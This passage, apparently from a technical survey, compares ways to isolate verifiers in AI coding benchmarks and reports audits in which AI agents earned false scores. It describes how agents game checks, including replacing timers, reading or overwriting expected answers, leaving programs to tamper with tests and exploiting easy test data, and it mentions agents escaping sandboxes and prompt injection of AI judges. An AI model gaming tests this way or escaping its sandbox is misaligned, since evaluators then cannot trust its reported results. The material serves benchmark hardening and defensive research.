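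Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and UK AISI reports that secure sandboxes were one of the reasons. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers used the sandboxing toolkit to run nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts at each. Strong isolation is particularly important for such tasks because the agent is told to break into a computer system, and the evaluator has to make sure it attacks only the intended one.

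Evaluators have also begun to test the sandboxes themselves. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their containers. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

### A verifier inside the sandbox

A sandbox protects the host from candidate code, but not a verifier running inside the same sandbox, because the barrier surrounds both.

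The IOI has had this problem since 2010, when submissions began receiving their input through function calls from the organisers' grading code, which runs in the same process. Mareš gives the example of a game in which the submission must find a secret whole number between 0 and 1,000,000 by asking at most 20 questions of the form "Is the number less than *x*?" Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so 20 questions are just enough for a good strategy.

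The grading code counts the questions, but it keeps the count in memory that the submission can change. A submission could restore that memory to an earlier state so that the questions it had asked since then no longer counted. The organisers made this harder by giving their functions obscure names and adding a secret string to the output, which helped them spot forged results. They still found some successful cheating in past contests.

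This kind of cheating happens inside the sandbox, so moving the whole process into a Firecracker machine would not prevent it. Nor would it stop the SWE-bench plug-in, which alters the test results from within the container where the tests run.

Mareš considers it futile to defend grading code that shares a process with the submission, and recommends checking answers outside the sandbox after the submission has stopped. That is impossible for a game like this one, where the grading code has to reply to each question. Mareš would run the grading code as a separate process outside the sandbox and have it exchange messages with the submission. If a task needs so many messages that this is too slow, the two processes can share a small block of memory. The grading code should then copy each message before checking it, so that the submission can't change the message after it is checked but before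 it is used.

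## Harness designs compared

Mareš's remedy moves only the grading code out of the submission's process. A coding harness has several programs to place: the reference, the timer, the code that compares answers, and the agent. Published designs differ mainly in which of these they separate from the candidate. The examples below apply each design to the toy sorting harness, starting with the least separation.

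### Everything in one process

The toy script uses this design, as did early KernelBench. No boundary separates the candidate code from the clock, the expected answer or the reference code.

The design does have advantages. Calling a function within a process takes almost no time, so the timer measures little besides the kernel. The reference also runs on the same GPU within moments of the candidate, which limits the effect of temperature drift. Zhong and colleagues also point out that KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks share one verifier that contains nothing task-specific. A flaw in that verifier affects all 100 tasks, but a single repair fixes them all, so building a better one takes little effort per task.

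### The candidate in its own process

SOL-ExecBench compiles and runs each submission in a separate process. Lin and colleagues prepare the reference's outputs and timings outside that process and pass them in as data. If a submission crashes, the harness discards the process and starts another, and a 300-second limit stops submissions that hang. Several GPUs can share a queue of submissions, but each GPU times only one submission at a time.

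This design closes some of the worst leaks in the toy harness. The candidate can't slow the reference or replace its functions, because the reference has already run elsewhere. The candidate also can't change the memory of the process that will score the next submission. The harness reports only the candidate's running time in milliseconds, which a later step converts into a score using a baseline that Lin and colleagues keep private.

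The timer and the expected outputs are still in the candidate's process, though both belong outside it. Because the timer runs there, the harness needs its checks on function addresses, threads and streams. The expected outputs are there because the harness sends them in for the comparison. METR saw o3 search a running program for this kind of answer.

The second problem is easy to avoid in the toy harness. The new version has two programs, and `data` and `expected` are the same lists as before:

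```python
# judge.py: this process never imports the candidate
import json
import subprocess
import sys

result = subprocess.run(
    [sys.executable, "run_candidate.py"],
    input=json.dumps(data),
    capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=300,
)
actual = json.loads(result.stdout)
correct = (actual == expected)
```

```python
# run_candidate.py: this process never receives the expected answer
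import json
import sys
import candidate

numbers = json.load(sys.stdin)
print(json.dumps(candidate.sort_list(numbers)))
```

The harness sends the unsorted list to the candidate code and receives its answer, both only as text. `json.loads` builds ordinary lists, numbers and strings from that text, so an object with its own rule for equality can't reach the harness.

The two processes still share a file system, so the candidate could open the harness's files unless a sandbox prevents it. Lin and colleagues use a language model to look for unauthorised file access in the source code. They also have a person check any solution before it becomes a new scoring baseline. This extra check makes sense because a false baseline time would lower the score of every later honest submission.

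*FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) covers kernels for language model inference, and it too isolates runs to prevent false timings. According to its documentation, a run tests every combination of task, submitted solution and workload. For each one, it checks the output against the reference, measures the speed and saves a record. The benchmark can then insert the best kernels into the software that serves a language model, without changing that software's code.

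### Credit for the candidate's own kernel

Running the candidate and reference in separate processes does not show whether the candidate's own code produced the answer. If the task were to write a new sorting algorithm, a candidate could call Python's built-in sort and return the right answer quickly without implementing a new algorithm. GPU candidates can do the same by calling the manufacturer's library.

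CANN Bench, by Gao and colleagues, gives credit for speed only if the harness can attribute the measured time to the candidate's own kernel running on the Huawei chip. The harness gets its timings from a profiler, which records each kernel the chip runs. A candidate that hands the work to an existing library operation, or moves it to the main processor, gets no credit for speed.

Compiling is worth 20 of the 100 points, correct answers 30 and speed 50, so a candidate that gets correct answers by calling a library could still keep 50 points. But the submission rules forbid such calls, and the harness may reject the candidate outright. Gao and colleagues can also prevent the system from silently substituting a preinstalled version of the operation when they use dedicated evaluation machines.

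Seeing the kernel run does not prove that it produced the answer. CANN Bench therefore combines the rule with other measures:

- Each operation gets a fresh process.
- The 20 public test cases for an operation all have different total input sizes, so an answer left over from one case will usually have the wrong size for the next.
- A server is to hold another 80 cases per operation that developers never see, although Gao and colleagues had not yet opened it when they published.
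- The reference normally runs on the main processor, with 64-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues chose this for accuracy, but it should also keep the reference's answers out of the chip's memory.

The profiler itself needs protection because the harness reads its measurements through the same Python software the candidate uses. Gao and colleagues reject runs whose timing or profiling functions they no longer trust, and have a human review candidates that load precompiled code.

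### A service timed by an outside client

RealisticTritonBench keeps the timer outside the candidate's process. Huang and colleagues run each candidate kernel inside its original AI software. A client outside that process records how long a language model takes to produce its first token and the average time for each later one. A separate program measures the model's accuracy on a standard set of questions.

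A simple example would be a sorting server that runs the candidate code. The client would send a list, start its own clock, and stop it when the sorted list came back. Only requests and replies would pass between client and server, so the candidate could not replace the clock or do necessary work outside the timed period.

Stored answers are also much less useful in this design. Each kernel's output goes into the model's next calculation, and the model may call the kernel thousands of times with different data, so a stale result would soon damage the text the model generates.

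Testing the whole system also catches honest mistakes that a test of the kernel alone would miss. On average, the models' kernels passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks, but only 19% of attempts also preserved the model's accuracy and speed. One kernel added numbers in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. Each call was accurate enough to pass, but the errors added up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens and lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues argue that no fixed tolerance in a unit test can determine whether such an error matters, because that depends on the model and how people use it.

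The unit tests are less well protected than the client because they use each project's own pytest commands, which normally load the code under test into pytest's process. The client runs in a separate process, but this does not stop the server from opening the client's files. A thorough version of this design would put the client and the accuracy questions in a different container.

### The agent and the verifier in separate containers

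So far, the boundaries have separated the harness from finished code. An agent can also change its working environment before it submits anything. Wang and colleagues turned the lessons of their audit into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Six of them concern isolation:

| What the checklist asks for | What it protects against |
| --- | --- |
| The evaluation code runs outside the agent's container or virtual machine | Replaced programs, libraries and settings |
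| The agent's file system contains no reference answers or scoring criteria | Copied answers |
| The agent can read, but not change, any test files and scoring tools it has access to | Edited tests |
| The harness copies the agent's work out before inspecting it | Interference from programs the agent has left behind |
| The harness checks that its own scripts are unchanged before running them | Edits that got past the other measures |
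| If the agent and the evaluation code have to share an environment, file permissions separate them | Forged result files |

In AgentBench, the container that handled database tasks ran as root and had access to the host's Docker socket, though the tasks needed neither. Any code in that container could have used the socket to control other containers on the host, so putting the verifier in a separate container would have added little protection.

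By default, Harbor follows only part of this advice. It runs the verifier in the agent's container, though a task's author can assign the verifier and the agent to different user accounts. *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, in Harbor's documentation, explains that Harbor's task format also prevents a common error in the original benchmark, where task authors accidentally built the tests into the agent's container.

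The separate mode that Harbor introduced in May 2026 goes much further. The task author lists the files that the verifier will need, which Harbor calls artifacts. When the agent finishes, Harbor copies those files into a new container, whose image already includes the tests, and runs the tests there. Prime Intellect, an AI company whose software can run Harbor tasks, also stops the agent's main container before separate grading begins, so a program still running there can't affect the result.

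For the toy task, the list would contain one file, `candidate.py`. Even if the agent had replaced the Python interpreter, forged a library or filled the results folder with perfect scores, none of those changes would be carried over.

A task may include side services, such as a database that the agent has been using. According to Harbor's instructions for converting tasks, the verifier can still connect to services that survive, so the agent's changes to the database can reach the verifier without being on the list of files. Some tasks are meant to test these changes, and the verifier then has to treat the database's contents as untrusted.

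The other route is `candidate.py` itself. If the tests import it, they bring back all the problems of a shared interpreter, as the SWE-bench plug-in would. Closing this route requires another boundary inside the second container.

### Tests that the agent never sees

*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 28 models could move 30 standard numerical programs from ordinary C code to an NVIDIA GPU. Each agent received the original program, one example and a simple check it could run itself. The real correctness test, the speed test and the test data stayed outside the agent's sandbox, and the agent had no network access.

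When the agent finished, a fixed script that used no language model combined the candidate's code with the test program and ran the result. The score compared the running time with a calculated physical limit, so the candidate had no reference timing on the GPU to inflate.

In the toy harness, the agent would get a task description and one short practice list. It could not read the real lists or find out which function the harness uses as its clock. Hiding the tests makes an attack on the verifier much harder to plan, but doesn't protect the verifier once the candidate is running. Omokage's script links the candidate's code with the test program, so the two probably share a process.

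Hidden tests can also have patterns that an agent can guess. One of the 30 programs finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In an early round, the lengths of the connections were random whole numbers from 0 to 256. Each point had so many connections that about 25 of them had length zero. These were enough to link the whole network, so every correct answer was zero. Four models wrote programs that exploited this and ran 24 to 78 times faster than the limit allowed for a full calculation.

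Five models found a similar shortcut in a program for solving equations. The models were told that the numbers would have a convenient structure, and they switched to a quick method that can fail without it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues classed both cases as reward hacking. The second classification is debatable, since the task guaranteed that structure.

All the agents ran again in a second round, which used measured delays between computers on the internet instead of the original network, and general equations instead of the original ones. This time only one solution to either task beat the limit, and it did so by using lower-precision arithmetic. The isolation had worked in both rounds, but the first set of test data was too easy.

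Even good hidden tests miss some bugs. Omokage uses one language model to look for errors beyond the tested inputs and another agent to confirm them by running the code. The first reported 77 possible bugs in solutions that had passed, and the second reproduced 56. Many were minor, but 28 solutions no longer counted as passing.

Models can still recognize a well-known task when the tests are hidden. At least 653 of the 840 solutions mentioned the standard name of the program being converted, so the models may have remembered earlier versions from training.

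### Which design closes which leak

The table compares the designs as used in their published examples. For the service, it covers the speed and accuracy tests but not the unit tests.

| Leak | One process (early KernelBench) | Own process (SOL-ExecBench) | Service and outside client (RealisticTritonBench) | Separate containers (Harbor) | Hidden tests (Omokage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
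| Replaced clock or comparison code | Open | Partly closed | Closed | Open if the tests import the candidate | Open, but harder to aim at |
| Reference's output left in GPU memory | Open | Closed | Closed | Depends on the verifier | Depends on the verifier |
| Slowed reference | Open | Closed | Closed if the reference has its own server | Depends on the verifier | Closed |
| Work hidden from the timer | Open | Partly closed | Closed | Depends on the verifier | Depends on the verifier |
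| Altered files and tools | Open | Open, apart from source review | Open without a further sandbox | Closed, except for files in the submission | Closed, except for files in the submission |
| Expected answers within reach | Open | Open | Partly closed | Closed, except for published answers | Closed, except for remembered answers |
| Test data that allows a shortcut | Open | Open | Partly closed | Open | Open |

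"Depends on the verifier" appears often in the last two columns because those designs control what the agent can reach, not how the verifier later runs the candidate. The designs can therefore be combined. A speed benchmark could hide its tests, copy one file out of the agent's container, run that file in a fresh process, and compare the answer in another process, since each step prevents leaks that the others don't.

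None of the designs closes the loophole in the table's last row. The service comes closest because its test data comes from a working language model, so an agent can't easily predict the numbers its kernel will receive.

### Reading the candidate's output as data

Even a harness with many isolation boundaries must run the candidate code in some process, and the candidate can control whatever that process reports. The harness can't rely on that process to report whether the answer is correct, so it has to compare the answer itself, outside the process. This comparison is easy to set up when the answer is a list of numbers.

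GPU kernels produce larger answers, but copying them out is still practical. A 4096 × 4096 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes about 34 megabytes. Copying it over a 25-gigabyte-per-second connection takes about 1.3 milliseconds, and this happens after the timer has stopped. The comparison process can then check the output against its own copy of the expected answer, which never has to enter the candidate's process.

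Repairs to existing software are much harder to handle this way. A typical SWE-bench test calls functions deep inside a project and examines the objects they return. Candidate code defines those objects, and converting them all to plain data would mean rewriting thousands of tests.

Some projects can be tested from a separate process. A test for a web server can send it requests, as RealisticTritonBench's client does, and a test for a command-line program can read its printed output. Tests for a library that draws charts or handles dates, however, have to import it into their own process. The harness can still keep the agent away from the verifier, but once these tests begin, it has to rely on imperfect checks.

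Plain data also causes a small problem for honest candidates. In the new toy harness, a candidate that prints a debugging message fails because `json.loads` can't read the message as part of a list. Writing the answer to a separate file would avoid this.

### Outside timers and short kernels

An outside timer is hard to tamper with, but it also measures the time needed to send the input, start the work and return the answer. If this overhead is *o*, the harness reports:

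$$\text{measured speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}} + o}{T_{\text{candidate}} + o}$$

Suppose the reference takes 2 milliseconds, the candidate takes 1, and overhead adds 50 to each. The true speedup is 2, but the harness reports 52 / 51, or about 1.02. Ordinary noise could hide a difference that small.

Many GPU kernels run for far less time than this, so an outside client cannot usefully time a single kernel. Smithery's *Guide for benchmarking FlashInfer kernels with CUPTI timing* warns that even the usual GPU timing markers lose accuracy for kernels that take 5 to 50 microseconds, because of synchronisation overhead. It recommends using CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, for those kernels.

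The overhead in RealisticTritonBench is the rest of the language model, and it affects what the benchmark can detect. A candidate passes the speed test if the whole system runs at no less than 98% of the original speed. Huang and colleagues chose this margin to allow for small fluctuations, and their measurements varied by about 1% between runs. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, a version that takes 40% longer still passes:

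$$\frac{1}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 1.4} \approx 0.98$$

That may be acceptable to a user, who would hardly notice the delay, but a benchmark of kernel-writing skill should not miss it.

A harness can reduce the overhead per call by batching many calls into one request. With 1,000 calls, the measured speedup in the example above becomes 2,050 / 1,050, or 1.95, close to the true speedup. The inputs must then differ between calls, or the candidate could compute the answer once and return the stored result for the other 999.

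Using both kinds of timer would give some of the benefits of each, because the timer in the candidate's process is precise and the outside timer is hard to falsify. If the inside timer reports 0.01 milliseconds per call, 1,000 calls should take about 10 milliseconds plus overhead. An outside reading of 1,050 milliseconds would show that the inside timer had missed nearly all the work. The check would not catch small discrepancies, because the overhead is never known exactly.

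### References timed on another machine

A reference timed in advance may have run on different hardware from the candidate. If the candidate's GPU is 5% faster, an exact copy of the reference will get a speedup of 1.05. Locking the clock speed removes part of this difference. An evaluator can also run a fixed test kernel on both machines and adjust the stored time, although the test kernel and the reference may not slow down by the same amount on a weaker GPU.

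Occasionally the difference is much larger. One GPU in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' pool stopped working, and 30 agent sessions ran on it before anyone noticed. Of the 27 sessions that never had a working GPU, 23 still produced code that later passed the tests, because the agents checked their work on the CPU. But without timings, the agents had to guess which version was fastest, and none beat the physical limit. Two of the models also tried to escape the sandbox, in nine sessions in total. The researchers reran the affected sessions on working GPUs, though a short health check at the start of each session would have taken less work.

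Running the verifier on a different machine can be useful when speed isn't part of the score, and Harbor lists this among the advantages of its separate mode. A verifier that needs little memory can run on a small machine, and its software can be installed in advance, so a failed download won't spoil the result.

### Honest work that the rules exclude

SOL-ExecBench bans extra streams because its timer runs in the candidate's process. Lin and colleagues suggest that better stream checks could eventually replace the ban. A timer outside that process makes the ban unnecessary, so a benchmark that uses one for long-running kernels could allow extra streams.

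CANN Bench's rule on credit has a similar drawback. It gives no points for speed when an agent calls a well-tested library, though that is often the best decision in ordinary engineering. The rule suits a benchmark that measures whether an agent can write kernels, but it would be wrong for one that measures whether an agent can make a program faster by any reasonable means.

A verifier in a separate container can't check work that can't be copied as a file. According to Harbor, the verifier gets only the copied files, without running programs or the rest of the container's state. If the task is to start a web server and keep it running, the verifier has to restart the server from its configuration. The instructions need to say that the server must be able to restart by itself, or the harness may fail an agent that did everything else correctly.

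Task authors can also make mistakes, such as putting the list of files in the wrong part of the configuration file. Harbor's conversion instructions for Terminal-Bench 3 warn that the software ignores a misplaced list without an error message. The verifier then receives nothing, and every agent fails. Running the sample solution through the whole process before releasing the benchmark would reveal the mistake.

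### The price of a fresh environment

Starting another container takes about a second, which hardly matters for an agent that works for an hour. Moving large files can matter more. Prime Intellect limits the files copied from each attempt to 32 mebibytes (about 34 megabytes) by default and holds them in the host's memory until grading. Tasks that produce a trained model or a disk image need a higher limit. If 100 attempts finish together and each has a 10-gigabyte model, the host may need a terabyte of memory. The harness would then have to grade the attempts in smaller groups or store the files on disk.

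GPUs are the more expensive resource. Omokage gave every session its own GPU, and the 840 sessions lasted 909 hours in total. The large Claude models spent 29% to 60% of their session time running tools, and most of the other models spent less than 20%. The rest of the time, the agents were waiting for the language model, and their GPUs were probably idle. Sharing GPUs while the agents write code, and reserving one only for the final timing, would waste less GPU time. But the agents would get noisier measurements while they worked, and could choose a slower version as a result.

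Running the language models cost $7,128 at list prices, or about $8.50 per session. Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran each model only once on each task because repeating all the sessions was impractical. Evaluators with a fixed budget must therefore choose between stronger isolation, more repetitions and more tasks.

Fixing a flaw after models have been evaluated adds the cost of rerunning them. After replacing the easy test data in two tasks, the researchers had to run all 28 models on those tasks again. If they reran nothing else, that took 56 sessions and cost roughly $475 at the average price per session. A late fix costs more on a public leaderboard, because the old scores are no longer comparable and outside developers have to pay for their own reruns.

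## Testing a harness by attacking it

Benchmark makers can avoid some repairs after release by attacking their own verifiers beforehand. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers did this by writing submissions meant to earn full marks without doing the work. Whenever one succeeded, they added a check and tested it on the attack and the reference solutions. The finished verifiers run candidate code under an account that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs.

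Other researchers have used AI agents for these attacks, since agents can attack hundreds of tasks. They report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to cheat that the verifier accepts. This rate means little without the share of honest solutions the verifier accepts, because a verifier that rejected everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

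The audit by Wang and colleagues, which uncovered the SWE-bench plug-in and several other flaws described above, used a tool called BenchJack. It takes a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent reads the benchmark's code and maps how scoring works, including each point where the candidate's data reaches the verifier.
2. It looks for flaws from a list of eight classes. Ordinary code-scanning tools help with the easy cases, such as a verifier that runs text as code.
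3. It writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to cheat on as many tasks as possible.

The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. The auditing agent, however, can read all the source code, so the results show what a well-informed model could achieve by cheating. They don't measure how often models cheat.

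| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment or a process |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs text that the agent supplied |
| Prompt injection | An AI judge follows instructions hidden in the agent's answer |
| Weak string matching | A long answer passes because it happens to contain the right word or number |
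| Gaps in scoring logic | A submission that crashes the scoring code does not count as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The harness takes the score from a log or file that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task. The exploit worked on all of its database questions but not on the whole collection.

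BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but that total is a poor measure of how insecure the benchmarks were. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Many of the scoring flaws would be hard to exploit on their own. Isolation failures were relatively few, but one could be enough to fake every result, so a team could fix most of the flaws on its list and still have a benchmark that anyone could cheat completely.

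One round of patches did not secure SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had held up best: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena (web browsing) and OSWorld (desktop computing). The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

These four were a favourable selection, because the researchers picked them for how well the first patches had worked. BenchJack both found the flaws and measured the result, so zero means only that it could find no more exploits. The loop Wang and colleagues describe has no step in which an agent tries to solve the task honestly, so a patch that blocked correct solutions could go unnoticed.

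Some checks need no AI attacker. In their checklist, Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that submits empty answers. If it scores above zero on a task, that task's scoring logic has a flaw.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues first audited 1,968 tasks from five collections of terminal tasks. They told three frontier models to pass each task by a shortcut, without showing them the verifier's code. An AI judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. They published the 323 tasks and 3,632 recorded hacks as a dataset called Terminal Wrench.

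In this audit, 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were hackable, whereas BenchJack had broken nearly all of Terminal-Bench's tasks. BenchJack probably broke more because it could read the harness and look for a flaw common to every task, while the attackers in this audit saw one task at a time and had to guess how the verifier worked. The count of 13 is also uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 3,632 hacks but assigns them to 409 of 1,860 tasks, including 47 of the 89. The collections overlap, so the two papers may have treated duplicates differently.

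A single task often had several flaws. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents exploited it in three ways, and blocking any one would have left the other two: some installed empty packages with the right names, some started a fake process, and others replaced the program that the verifier used to query the display.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop that attacks again after each repair. It has three roles:

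- The **hacker** tries to get full marks without doing the task, with up to three attempts per round.
- The **fixer** studies a successful attack and changes the verifier to block it.
- The **solver** attempts the task honestly. If the new verifier rejects its solution, the loop discards the change and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The loop stops when the hacker fails all three attempts, or after ten rounds of attack. A fairly cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, served as hacker and fixer, and stronger models then attacked the result. To make up for the weaker model, the researchers let the hacker read the verifier's source code. They also let fixers working on different tasks share general repairs.

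### Six layers of defence on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks, which share one verifier, and tested the outcome on a matrix multiplication task. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the test attacks without being shown the verifier. It followed one of 15 published cheating strategies in 133 attacks and had no hints in another 49. An attack counted as successful if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12x.

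The published strategies' success rate fell from 62% to 0%, and the success rate of the attacks without hints fell from 76% to 0%. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without hints fell from 61% to 0%.

The final verifier had six layers of defence:

| Layer | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Process isolation | Runs the reference and the candidate in separate processes |
| Protection from runtime patching | Saves trusted Python and PyTorch objects before loading the candidate |
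| Limits on introspection | Stops the candidate from inspecting the functions that called it |
| Type checks | Rejects objects that postpone the calculation until after timing |
| Timing checks | Waits for work in all GPU streams and varies the warm-up |
| Unpredictable seeds | Prevents the candidate from predicting the test inputs |

Every layer came from fixers working on other tasks, 13 of them. Sharing repairs and reading the source both made a large difference. Without either, the hacker gave up after two rounds and the loop marked the verifier as robust, but 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks with published strategies still worked, and Opus 4.7's success rates had not fallen.

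### Honest solutions that the verifier rejected

On KernelBench, the reference solution stood in for the AI solver to save money, so nothing stopped fixers from blocking PyTorch's tool for compiling custom GPU code, the problem described earlier. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks and honest solutions, before and after the researchers relaxed the verifier:

| Round | Version of the verifier | Published strategies that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
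| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Original | 62% | 98% |
| 5 | As the loop left it | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | Relaxed | 41% | 98% |
| 8 | As the loop left it | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | Relaxed | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | As the loop left it | 0% | 94% |
| 13 | As the loop left it | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | Relaxed | 0% | 98% |

The recovery in round 11 was partly luck. A fixer happened to test the new defences on a custom kernel, saw the kernel fail, and narrowed the defence responsible. Over the next two rounds, the fixer imported the faulty version again from other tasks, where nobody had run that test, so sharing repairs also spread a mistake.

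After the loop ended, the researchers gave the fixer one honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer removed two defences, the part of the introspection limits that had disabled the compiling tool and a form of per-trial isolation that ran each trial in a new thread to catch candidates that moved their work to the background.

The new threads had broken some honest kernels that opened a connection to NVIDIA's mathematics library in the first trial and reused it later, because the connection did not work in another thread. Opus 4.7 often wrote kernels this way, while Gemini usually relied on PyTorch's own connection. This explains why the round 11 verifier accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and only 22% of Opus's.

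Removing per-trial isolation did not raise the attack success rate in the final version, because other checks still blocked background threads and the reference and candidate still ran in separate processes. At round 5, however, the same two changes raised the success rate of published strategies from 5% to 41%. Much of the verifier's apparent security at that point probably came from rejecting nearly every custom kernel, including legitimate ones.

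### More varied tasks on Terminal-Bench

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this time with an AI solver. These tasks have little in common, and the results were less impressive:

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks with a published strategy | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 76.1% | 65.2% |

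All eight published strategies interfered with programs or files that the verifier depends on. The agent and the verifier shared a container, so the fixer had to defend the verifier from inside an environment the attacker had already controlled. The most successful strategy left a program running to tamper with the tests once they arrived, and its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%.

The revised tests accepted fewer honest attempts because they defined a correct answer more narrowly. On one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test caught faked results but also rejected honest solutions that made reasonable changes to the model.

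In an ordinary evaluation, the hardened verifier could add more errors than it removes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts are attacks made without hints and the rest are honest. At the rates above, the hardened verifier would prevent about 11 false passes but reject about 104 honest solutions that the original accepted. These numbers would be equal only if about a third of attempts were attacks. A stricter verifier may be more useful in training, where every false pass can reinforce cheating.

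Some tasks had flaws that no change to the verifier could fix. One required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside a container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Moving the verifier before the loop starts

The follow-up by Zeng and colleagues, published in October 2026, begins by moving the verifier into a separate sandbox. The harness copies over only a list of files, and the fixer can shorten that list as well as change the verifier. Each repair must pass an AI review, accept a stored set of honest solutions, and let a new agent solve the task without help. They tested the results with Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

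| Attempts accepted | Original | Separate sandbox | After the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks with published strategies | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks by an agent that could read the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The separate sandbox stopped most of the published strategies before anyone repaired a verifier, and it did so without hurting honest attempts. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without the sandbox, 82.0% of attacks with those strategies still succeeded. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that isolation should come before individual checks.

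But separation barely hindered an attacker that could read the verifier. Such an agent can put false data or malicious code into the files the harness copies, as with the SWE-bench plug-in. Only the rounds of repair reduced these attacks, and most still worked.

Without the three checks on each repair, only 71.2% of honest attempts would have been accepted. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the list was missing a file that a new honest solution needed. The new agent's failure revealed the problem, and the fixer added the file.

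Running the loop cost an estimated $1.45 in AI fees per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task. These estimates leave out some calls to the judges and reviewers, but a benchmark maker could still afford to rerun the loop whenever a stronger model appears.

### What a success rate of zero can show

If *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest true success rate *p* that remains reasonably likely is the one that would give no successes 5% of the time:

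$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives a limit of 2.2% for the 133 attacks with published strategies on KernelBench and 5.9% for the 49 without hints. The 2.2% limit is too low because the 133 attacks were repeated attempts at only 15 strategies. If attempts at the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 15 independent attacks, and the limit rises to 18%.

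These limits apply only to attackers like those in the test. None of the test attacks had succeeded since round 8, but the loop's own hacker, which could read the verifier, was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues compared attacks with and without access to the verifier on 53 KernelBench tasks. After hardening, all of Opus 5's attacks failed when it could not read the verifier, with or without hints. When it could, 81.1% succeeded. The remaining flaws were therefore easy to find with the source code. Many benchmarks publish their verifiers, and a model may have seen the code in training, so evaluators should not assume that attackers will have to guess how the verifier works.

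Testing one task was a reasonable way to check whether the shared verifier blocks a replaced clock or a slowed reference, but it is weak evidence about flaws specific to other tasks, such as the near-zero outputs described earlier.

One task from the follow-up, which asks for the average along one dimension of a large array, illustrates how attacks change as a verifier improves:

| What the candidate could use | What it did to the score | Repair |
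| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference outputs it could overwrite | A wrong answer matched | Copy over only the solution file |
| Reference outputs it could read | A copied answer passed | Run the candidate before the reference |
| A reference module it could change | The comparison was no longer valid | Run the candidate under a restricted account |
| A fixed order of checks and timing | Correct answers were needed only during the checks | Check the output of every timed run |
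| The same input in every timed run | A stored answer passed without new work | Use a new input for each run |

After the fifth repair, three more attacks failed and the loop stopped. All five repairs were standard defences that other harnesses already used in some form. A designer who had built them in from the start could have spent those rounds looking for less familiar flaws.

### Hidden tests and AI judges

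A harness can also try to detect cheating by testing the finished code on cases the agent has never seen, or by having a language model read the code. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these methods on 154 difficult programming-contest problems. The agents could read and edit the test files, but the researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

Across three coding agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacking, three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. So a failed hidden test justified a closer look but didn't prove cheating.

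Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's programs passed every test by using a shortcut, because the hidden cases came from the same poorly varied collection as the visible ones.

The AI judges did better. On problems with a clear correct answer, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, it raised two false alarms and missed two known hacks. Only 12 of the 308 submissions in the whole comparison were bad, and the researchers did not review most of the submissions that no method had flagged, so some hacks may have gone undetected. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which judges performed substantially worse on SWE-bench.

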